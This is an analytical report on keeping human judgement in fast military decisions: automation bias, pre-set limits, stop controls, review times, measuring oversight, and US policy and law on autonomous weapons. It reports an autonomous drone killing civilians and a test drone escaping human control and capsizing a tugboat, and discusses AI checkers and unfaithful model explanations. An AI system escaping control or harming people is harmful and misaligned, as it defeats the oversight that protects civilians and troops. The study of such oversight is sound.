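Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that people should keep the decision, at least in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, he led a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

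Ramos's story is a surprising one to tell in defence of human judgement, because he accepts that software might have flagged a contradiction and changed the outcome. He objects to letting software make the final decision, because a soldier in a street has to infer what people intend. A figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and Ramos thinks a system that matches patterns cannot understand the difference. He may be right about today's systems, but he supports the claim with an argument and his own experience, not a comparison of error rates.

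His story does suggest using the machine differently, to look for mistakes in the person's decision. That avoids part of the problem of automation bias, because the officer has to form a view before seeing the software's. It still fails if the officer and the software rely on the same wrong information.

Ramos also thinks autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. But the sky over Iraq in 2003 was full of clutter. Hawley notes that the Army had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaking an airliner for a target was much less likely than at the altitudes where aircraft fly.

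Hawley supports neither side completely. He thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where an operator who intervenes too often could let some through. But he thinks Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft from the beginning. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that criticism of one kind of military AI system often does not apply to another.

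Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the conditions for real review can be restored. Hill and Gerras imagine a war in which everyone is overloaded at once and nobody can slow down. If they are right about such a war, telling officers to concentrate harder won't help, but that doesn't justify delegating decisions whose deadlines commanders set themselves.

### Whether a person in the loop was ever a safeguard

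Some experts think this debate puts too much weight on having a person in the loop. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) writes that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She also argues that requiring human control has never been standard practice when people hand tasks to machines, in business or in the armed forces.

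Her best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible, and the flight manual says to monitor the launch closely but stay "out of the loop".

The catapult launch shows that human control is not always safer. But a launch is nearly the same every time, engineers can test it thousands of times, everybody agrees on what counts as success, and the pilot has to pay attention for only a few seconds. Deciding whether a radar track is a friendly aircraft has none of these advantages when the identification equipment is broken and the enemy is trying to deceive the crew.

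The historical claim also fits weapons less well than it fits autopilots. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, US law required "positive human control" of automated air defence systems for about two decades before 2017.

But Hawley's account of that requirement supports Kahn's main point. Nobody clearly defined the requirement, and in practice it often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

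Kahn also wants to keep people involved. She wants armed forces to test how people and machines work together and to train users accordingly, while commanders and operators remain responsible for the results. A rule requiring a person can be part of that, but it does little if the person cannot discover that the machine is wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and the authority not to fire, but they needed a working link to headquarters and the missing identification codes.

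## Ways to keep human judgement in fast decisions

People can apply judgement before a system acts, while it acts or afterwards, and a force with no time at one stage may have plenty at another. For example, someone could have supplied the Patriot crew's missing identification codes days before the Tornado appeared.

Armed forces have little direct evidence about which methods work. Kahn and colleagues note that few researchers have studied automation bias in military settings, so much of the evidence below comes from hospitals, airports and online experiments.

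### Limits set in advance

Before switching a system to automatic, a commander can set limits on what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Kahn describes software that lets operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which a weapon may attack them. Such limits are useful when there is too little time for a person to decide. They also help an operator who runs many machines, because one set of limits can cover a whole group.

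Suppose six airliners an hour cross the area that a ship defends, and the system would mistake one in 1,000 for a missile. If the system ran in automatic mode all day, it would encounter 144 airliners and have about a 13 per cent chance of firing on at least one. Limiting automatic mode to 20 minutes would reduce this to two airliners and a 0.2 per cent chance. A limit on the number of shots helps when a single fault, such as a failure of the equipment that reads civilian codes, makes the system misidentify every airliner. The system might then fire at each one it encounters, but a limit of two shots would stop it after the second.

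The same limit is a weakness if an attacker learns of it and sends three missiles. The system could prompt the crew for permission to continue, but that helps only if they have time to answer.

Limits written for one situation can also be dangerous in another. A captain might allow automatic fire after nine in the evening because all friendly aircraft should have landed by then. If one jet is late, the order would still allow the ship to fire on it. The crew of the *Gettysburg* wrongly believed that all their aircraft had landed, and an automatic system with the same false information would have made the same mistake faster. Such an order should therefore state its assumptions and expire after a short time. It could also lapse if the data link that shows friendly aircraft fails, although an enemy could then switch off the ship's defences by jamming the link.

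Limiting the area where an autonomous weapon can operate does little to protect civilians who live there. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in Ukraine.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputes the common view that higher stakes always make a person in the loop more necessary. It argues that people in a crisis must decide quickly on incomplete information, so their oversight corrects errors less well. That is a good reason to move judgement earlier when time is short, but not whenever stakes are high, because many grave decisions are slow. For example, the school in Minab had been on a target list for years.

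### Playbooks and tests

A playbook is a set of plans that people and machines have rehearsed together, so that a commander can start a complicated action with a short order. In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, a student report from the US Army War College, Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024) expect playbooks to suit forces that combine people and machines. Their forecast is based on interviews and published work rather than a trial, but the commander of the Fort Campbell swarm worked in much this way.

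Playbooks save time and let one person direct many machines, but a force has to rehearse them, and five plans in four kinds of conditions already make 20 combinations to practise. The greater danger is that a hurried commander picks the closest plan when none of them fits. Each plan should therefore list the observations that rule it out, and every playbook should include an order to hold or withdraw.

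Commanders can only set sensible limits if they know how the system behaves in the conditions they expect, and learning this takes many tests. A system that fails once in 100 cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, engineers would need about 30,000 clean tests. They can run that many in simulation, but simulations don't reveal mistakes in conditions that nobody simulated. The results must also reach the people who use the weapon, which did not happen with the Patriot.

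### Approving and stopping

When there is time for a person to approve each action, an officer can judge the evidence before or after seeing the machine's recommendation, and the order matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites experiments in which people who decided first were less likely to follow wrong advice. It also warns that experts who have already put in the effort may pay less attention to good advice. Deciding first need not slow people down, since one earlier study the paper cites found no difference in time spent.

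A stop control lets the machine act while a person watches. It can relieve an operator of many machines, since one command can halt them all, but it works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the signal to take effect < time until the harm

The operator of a Phalanx gun with a missile two seconds away fails this test because there is too little time to decide. Operators of slower machines can fail it too. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on such weapons, describes a US Navy trial in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. Three minutes is enough time to press a button, but pressing it doesn't help if the machine does not respond.

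One remedy is to make the machine stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. A boat that travels at 20 metres per second and needs a new signal every ten seconds can go at most 200 metres after losing contact before it begins to stop. However, an enemy can halt the whole fleet by jamming the signal. That risk may be acceptable for a boat on a test range but not for one protecting a harbour under attack.

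### Sending the hard cases to people

If there are too many recommendations to check properly, software can handle the easy ones and send the doubtful ones to a person. How much work this saves depends on how well the software identifies doubtful cases, which its accuracy does not measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same overall reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 1,000 recommendations a day and five minutes per check, the difference is eight hours of work a day.

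This kind of routing fails when the software is wrong but reports high confidence. An old photograph of a military compound may be clear, so the software may report little doubt even though the image is out of date. A headquarters should also check a random sample of the cases that the software rates as easy.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose taking the operator's workload into account as well. Their example is a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons while also watching for cyber attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many alerts come from harmless faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, so the technician learns to ignore the display.

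The proposed software would estimate workload from what the submarine is doing, without attaching sensors to anyone. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour would count as high load, and a training exercise as low. The software would also estimate exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine is communicating with the outside. It would show fewer minor alerts when load is high and more when exposure is high. For each alert, the software could handle it alone and log it, show the technician only the riskiest step in its reasoning, ask for a full review, or, if the submarine can transmit, send the case to specialists ashore.

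The idea is sensible and needs few resources, but nobody has shown that it works. Conklin and colleagues say that their central claim, that such data predict how well people review alerts, is a hypothesis and that the thresholds need calibrating. The estimate also covers the control room as a whole, so a technician who has slept only two hours counts as lightly loaded on a quiet watch.

The software could hide a real intrusion while the crew is busy. Conklin and colleagues would keep every hidden alert for later audit and require people to review a sample regularly. They also leave out some signals that an attacker could manipulate, such as how often the display changes. But an enemy could also manipulate the number of contacts, for instance by sending a few extra boats before a cyber attack.

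### A minimum review time

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to make a five-second wait the default before attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive the wait when they had to, or require a longer one where many civilians were present.

The rule would most affect weapons that would otherwise fire almost as soon as they found a target. It would have very little effect on targeting staff. The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was already well above the minimum.

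Some of the evidence for the figure is also weak. The group bases its upper bound on the finding about positions that were ten seconds out of date. But a display can keep updating while an operator waits, so the finding is little help in deciding how long the wait should be. The group also says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado shootdown, whereas the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute.

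The group accepts that a delay could give China or Russia an advantage if their weapons don't have one. During a five-second delay, an enemy drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres, which may take it behind a building. An opponent who knows the rule could expose drones for only four seconds at a time. Waivers reduce this danger, but they can become routine unless each one expires and somebody later asks why it was necessary.

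Making people wait also doesn't guarantee that they will think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people chose which ingredient on a plate to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or ask to see it. When the AI was wrong, people under these conditions found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who were given the advice with an explanation. People without AI managed 49 per cent. The three methods reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it, and the results do not show that waiting worked better than the other two.

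Other evidence on whether extra time helps is mixed. The 2023 study of time pressure cites an experiment in which people with more time relied less on the AI's suggestion and more on their own knowledge. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report earlier work in which forcing people to search difficult images for longer did not reduce the number of targets they missed. A required pause is therefore more likely to help if it comes with a task, such as opening the latest photograph of the building.

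### A second reviewer or a slower tempo

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each finds 70 per cent of errors and they work independently, together they find 91 per cent. But two people with the same training and the same information tend to miss the same things, and each may rely on the other to catch errors.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) examined how second inspectors behaved in a simulated medical search task. They spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they couldn't. Teams found more targets than individuals in both cases. A second targeting officer should therefore not see the first one's decision, and should preferably use a different source of information.

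Checking everything twice doubles the work, so it is a poor remedy for a headquarters that is already short of reviewers. Such a headquarters could reserve the second check for buildings near schools or hospitals. In a missile attack, there is usually no time for a second check.

A cap on tempo limits recommendations to the number that people can review. Ten reviewers with six productive hours a day can review 120 cases daily at half an hour per case. Unlike a minimum review time, a cap also removes the backlog that tempts people to rush.

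When cases wait for human review, some targets leave before anyone reviews them. An enemy can make this worse by putting out decoys. If 60 of a day's 120 cases are decoys, they take up half of the reviewers' time. An enemy who learns that approval usually takes ten minutes can also move its launchers after eight. Commanders can keep a few reviewers free for urgent cases, but they have to prevent staff from labelling every case as urgent.

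### Records, inquiries and withdrawal

People can examine a machine's decisions after an attack, when they have far more time. This does not help those the attack has already harmed, but it can prevent future mistakes.

A headquarters should record which version of the software was running and what data it used, as well as the recommendations and how reviewers checked them. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) notes that after a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. It warns that this becomes impossible if nobody can follow how an AI chose a target.

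Good records would solve part of that problem. With the original software and data, investigators can run the case again after changing one thing, such as replacing an old photograph with a new one. They cannot repeat an analyst's decision this way, because the analyst already knows the outcome. They should be wary of the software's written reasoning, though, since Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations often do not match how the model reached its answer.

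A commander also needs the authority to withdraw a system, preferably under a rule agreed before anyone has a stake in keeping the system or withdrawing it. If the rule is to suspend a system after two wrong attacks in 100, a system that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time would be suspended by chance in about a quarter of sets of 100 attacks. The commander may accept that risk when errors kill people, because a suspension gives investigators time to find out whether the errors were due to chance.

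This authority means little if the staff can no longer do the work themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models human skill and automated checking as two sources of evidence that can partly replace each other. Skilled people seem to add little while the automated checker works, but the number of missed errors depends heavily on them when it fails. A headquarters that has cut its analysts because the software worked well may have to keep using it even when it performs badly. It can avoid this by keeping some staff in reserve and having them regularly work without the software, though this reduces the financial saving.

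### Two proposals for redesigning oversight

Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University in April 2026, match the human role to five levels of autonomy. At the two lowest levels, software advises and people must question its output. At the middle level, it carries out limited tasks, which people review at fixed points. At the two highest levels, people do most of their work beforehand, through design, testing and rules about use. Annett and Giordano would also require auditable records, and human approval when a situation crosses certain escalation thresholds.

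The model is useful in showing that "human involvement" has to mean different things for different systems, but it does not define the thresholds or how long a review should take. It also calls for deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. These two rules conflict when a captain faces a possible missile approaching the ship near an airport, because the situation is both risky and urgent.

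*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), a later article in the same series, has a similar difficulty. It proposes that machines gather information and carry out orders at their own speed while people set the intent and limits from above, but also that people keep direct control at the moment of decision. A headquarters choosing buildings to attack can do both, but a crew with five seconds to decide can do so only if the decision in question is whether to switch on automatic mode.

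The War on the Rocks article is more optimistic about technology. It distinguishes between the question British legal advisers ask in targeting, whether a strike would be lawful, and the one policy advisers ask, whether the force should carry it out. In its hypothetical example, an enemy commander is in a building near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave the building. Calculation can't settle whether to strike, so someone has to weigh his escape against the collapse of the talks and take responsibility for the decision.

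Even here, people can do part of the work beforehand. If officials have already listed the people involved in talks, the software can refer any proposed strike on one of them to a senior officer. But the list would have to be very secret, and it would miss contacts that began yesterday.

The author also wants AI to act as a "red team", continually looking for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed target. This is attractive because the AI would look for faults in a recommendation instead of making the officer more likely to accept it. The main difficulty is false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as checkers of other models' work. The checkers missed only 1.4 per cent of the flawed work but rejected 39 per cent of the correct work. When they also saw a detailed account of how the other model reached its answer, they missed none of the flawed work but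 rejected 60 per cent of the correct work.

Those rates could still be useful if they held for targeting, but nobody has shown that they do. Of 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors, the first kind of checker would flag about 450, including nearly all the errors. If people reviewed only those, they would have less than half as much to check. If they still had to review all 1,000, they might learn to ignore the flags. A checker that relies on the same outdated photograph as the targeting software would also fail to flag the Minab school.

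### Measuring whether oversight works

Researchers disagree about how well people can oversee algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot do so reliably. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the results mixed.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a child-welfare hotline whose software had miscalculated some risk scores. Staff followed up around 30 per cent of the cases the software showed as lowest risk, and they often recognised serious cases despite wrongly low scores. They had other information about each family, which may explain why they did better than people who see only the machine's output. A military headquarters should therefore test how well its own reviewers catch errors instead of assuming that they will perform like either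 group.

The most direct test is to plant errors in reviewers' daily work, as in the fair trial of planning software described earlier. Airports already do something similar by adding stored images of guns and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

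In a study at one airport, screeners found 88 per cent of the planted items. However, screeners judged about a third of the images to be visibly flawed or unrealistic, such as one showing a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes will seem better at finding real threats than they are.

Planted cases also change how people behave. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Chen and Howe planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4 to 44 per cent. In their more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were about as good as before at telling images with targets from those without. A headquarters that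 plants errors only during an inspection will therefore measure reviewers who are more suspicious than usual, so it should plant a few all the time.

A headquarters that reviews 1,000 recommendations a day could plant 20 test cases among them and have 100 results in five days. That is enough to judge the group but not each person, since a reviewer who handles 16 cases a day would see a planted one only about every three days. If a reviewer approves a planted target, the system must block it from reaching a weapon.

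The headquarters also has to count the good recommendations that reviewers reject. Psychologists combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good recommendations has a d′ of about 2.1. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent but wrongly rejects 30 per cent has a d′ of about 1.8. The second reviewer catches more errors mainly by being more suspicious. A commander might still prefer the second reviewer if a wrong strike would kill civilians.

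If the scores are poor, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a way to find the cause by checking separately whether a warning sign was available in time, whether the person noticed it and how they interpreted it. Better data would have helped the *Gettysburg*'s crew, while the *Vincennes*' officers needed to notice the data they already had.

Override rates and time per case are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A careful reviewer and one who rejects at random can have nearly the same override rate, as the earlier table of three reviewers shows. Average time can also mislead. Reviewers who spend five minutes on every case may be waiting for a timer, while those who spend one minute on easy cases and 20 on doubtful ones seem to be thinking.

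The size of errors matters as well as their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in images. They abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors appeared to be larger under pressure.

Finally, a headquarters should plant equally difficult cases at different points in the shift. If reviewers catch 80 per cent in the first hour and 50 per cent in the sixth, shorter shifts will help. If they catch 50 per cent throughout, the problem is more likely to be training or the information on the screen. Asking reviewers whether they like the software can't replace this test, because in the 2021 experiment with ingredients, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

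### A ship and a targeting headquarters

The ship in the earlier section on time first sees a low missile at 28 km. The missile travels at 900 metres per second, which leaves the crew 15 seconds to decide, or 5 if it wants to keep time for a second shot. Ten more officers would not lengthen that time. A compulsory five-second wait would use up a third of the 15 seconds, or all of the 5.

The captain can spend 20 minutes on the decision before the attack. She might permit automatic fire for the next half hour, only towards the enemy coast and only at objects flying below 50 metres and closing faster than 600 metres per second. No airliner or fighter flies that fast so close to the sea. She limits the system to four interceptors and requires two sensors to agree on the speed, in case one is showing a false track. Before switching the system on, her crew checks the data link, the identification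 equipment and the list of friendly aircraft.

A person must still approve firing at slower objects, which leave more time to decide. By the earlier formula, the crew has at least 28 seconds at speeds up to 600 metres per second, and 68 seconds at 300. The limits can still fail if the attacker sends more missiles than the cap allows, or if both sensors are wrong.

Suppose a target-nomination cell, the group in a headquarters that checks proposed targets, receives 400 proposals a day, of which 40 are wrong. Its ten reviewers each have six hours a day for checking. Suppose also that in tests with planted errors, they catch 40 per cent of the errors when they spend nine minutes on a case and 80 per cent when they spend half an hour.

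| Choice | Cases checked per day | Time per case | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers check everything | 400 | 9 minutes | 24 |
| Ten reviewers, with a cap on tempo | 120 | 30 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| 34 reviewers | 400 | 30 minutes | 8 |

The cap leaves 280 proposals waiting each day. If most of the targets are bridges and depots, the delay may do little harm, and the commander can put the most valuable targets first. If they are launchers about to move, the extra 24 reviewers may be worth paying for.

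Pre-set limits would help this cell much less than they help the ship. A rule that allowed attacks on listed military buildings in one district would have allowed the strike on the Minab school, because the list was wrong. The ship's rule depends on speed and height, which its sensors can measure during the attack. The cell has to find out what a building is now, so a reviewer needs a recent picture and enough time to look at it.

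Some of the cell's targets may still need the ship's method. If a launcher in open desert has raised its missile and may fire within two minutes, a half-hour review would take too long. The commander could decide that morning to allow an immediate strike on any launcher that is seen preparing to fire and is at least two kilometres from the nearest building, and send all the others to the reviewers.

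## What US policy and international talks require of operators

A navy that lets a ship fire automatically for half an hour has to follow rules as well as judge whether doing so will work. The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version in January 2023.

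The central rule in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

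The rule concerns how engineers design a weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. A Patriot officer can exercise judgement by approving every launch or by deciding whether to switch on automatic mode. This flexibility is useful because a crew with 15 seconds to decide cannot work like a headquarters with a week. But it also makes the rule hard to enforce, because the directive gives no figure that a reviewer could cite to argue that 20 seconds per target is too short.

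### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target and whether an operator can intervene. Operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon.

| Class | The operator's part | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets; software may find, track and rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon | Not required |
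| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop the weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself | Required, except for certain kinds of defence |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, and may be unable to intervene afterwards | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The same drone can fall into different classes depending on how an officer uses it. If she sends it against a particular column of tanks, she has selected a specific group of targets. If she sends it to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, she has named only a type of target, and a drone that then picks which tanks to attack is acting as an autonomous weapon. A drone that its makers intend for both uses needs the review.

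Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intend, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the expected surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

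### The exception for fast attacks

Most missile defence is exempt from senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to protect a crewed ship or an occupied base from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Phalanx gun fits this description. The Pentagon has thus already accepted that people are too slow to approve each shot in these cases. The rules on design, testing, training and legal review still apply.

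The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets its operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The definition sets no minimum time for the operator to act, so a Phalanx gun can meet it even when a missile is too close for anyone to stop a mistaken first burst.

The exception covers defence but not searching for targets. A drone that patrols enemy territory and chooses missile launchers to attack needs the senior review, even if each launcher could fire within two minutes.

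### Testing and training

Before a weapon enters service, the Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its display must clearly show what the weapon will do and what the operator must do. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training and monitor for changes that require new tests.

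The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines. By that definition, the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 was a system failure even though the launcher worked, because an officer's order to get ready caused the launcher to fire. An investigator who uses this definition has to examine the design and training before blaming the officer.

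The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI and proof that engineers can reprogram them quickly, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far when it reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. But the directive leaves other officials to work out the minimum reliability, so a tester cannot tell from the text whether 300 trials without a failure are enough or 30,000 are needed.

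### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to cover most decision-support software, including software that ranks targets for a headquarters. When an officer chooses a building from such a list and orders a missile strike on it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. A strike like the one on the Minab school would not have triggered a senior review of the software that recommended the site.

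CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Testers would then have to examine how the software ranks targets as carefully as they examine the missile's guidance. But it is hard to decide what counts as part of such a system. A program that nominates targets clearly does, but a program that translates intercepted phone calls or an ordinary database of addresses might also affect who is attacked.

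The directive deals mainly with time, one of the three human limits. It sets no maximum number of recommendations per reviewer or drones per operator. A service could comply by giving one person a clear display and good training, and still assign that person far more work than anyone can do. The general rule on human judgement might forbid this, but someone would have to argue that in each case.

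### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

Although the memorandum calls for relaxing the rules, it also requires testing and reliable, controllable AI systems. "Controllability" means that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which describes a person on the loop better than one in it. Commanders remain accountable, but the memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force, so it requires the Pentagon neither to keep nor to drop the directive's central phrase.

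A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary seeking that outcome could try to cause such an accident, for instance by feeding false signals to a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

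This objection is more practical than the usual moral one because it applies even to a commander who cares only about winning. But Gallego's letter contains no evidence that the new text will be weaker. In it, he asks, among other things, whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm. That question matters more after Hegseth's cuts, which left one person on such work at Central Command. Gallego requested answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him before that deadline, the week after he sent the letter.

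Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision because he expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that do not attack them, but a less direct interest in protecting foreign civilians. The 2003 Patriot crews also had to rely on a system with known faults that their training had never covered.

Searches up to 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no revised directive, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine.

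### A targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

Bloomberg News reviewed the new doctrine and revealed it in June 2026, in a report that NDTV reprinted as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon approved the document in April but has not released it, although it is not classified. The only public edition dates from 2018.

In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon's planners describe a change from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move operators from in the loop to on the loop. They add that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

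Air Force planners were making this argument before 2010. The passage Bloomberg quotes does not identify which decisions are too fast for people. The word "may" also matters, because the chapter is a forecast, not an order to remove anyone.

The planners also warn in the document against relying too much on AI without human oversight. They keep commanders responsible for priorities, timing and compliance with the law, and add material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical. Another official told NOTUS that the directive maintains that an operator has always been in the loop. However, the directive's 2023 text defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further human action.

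### What Congress might add

The directive is a Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it. Members of Congress have proposed putting some of it into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would:

- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, along with the existing reviews
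- require a way to supervise each system, stop it and take manual control
- make the armed forces keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon

The records and the register may do more good than the phrase about judgement. Investigators could learn from them what a reviewer saw before a mistaken strike, and testers could find a fault after a near miss, before it killed someone. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement. That would extend the principle to some software the directive leaves out, although the bill does not explain what such judgement involves.

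The nuclear ban would also leave a gap, because it would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill to prohibit this, but the committee did not include it. A person would still decide whether to launch, but might be choosing among targets that software had selected.

Enforcing the bill would also depend on staff at the Pentagon's operational testing office, who would have to check that the weapons work against a capable enemy. But the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would separately require the Pentagon to study whether using AI makes soldiers lose essential skills.

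A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic helps explain the interest in a law. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. Contract disputes are a poor way to settle how much an operator must decide, because the answer would vary with the supplier.

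As of June, these provisions had not become law. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a shorter version that would require the Pentagon to update its own policy and leave it more freedom. NOTUS reported in mid-June that the Senate's bill had not reached the floor, and Liang thought its final passage was uncertain.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of armed conflict applies to anyone who uses these weapons, even if the directive is changed or withdrawn. Its fullest rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the same three basic duties.

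*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The treaty has no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to weigh them. *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a method that reduces harm to civilians, and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

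The treaty places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, not only on the person who fires the weapon. A general who approves a target list may bear more responsibility than the sailor who launches the missile. Legal responsibility also depends on the information a person could reasonably have had at the time. A mistake is therefore not automatically a crime, but an officer cannot excuse one by avoiding information that was easy to get.

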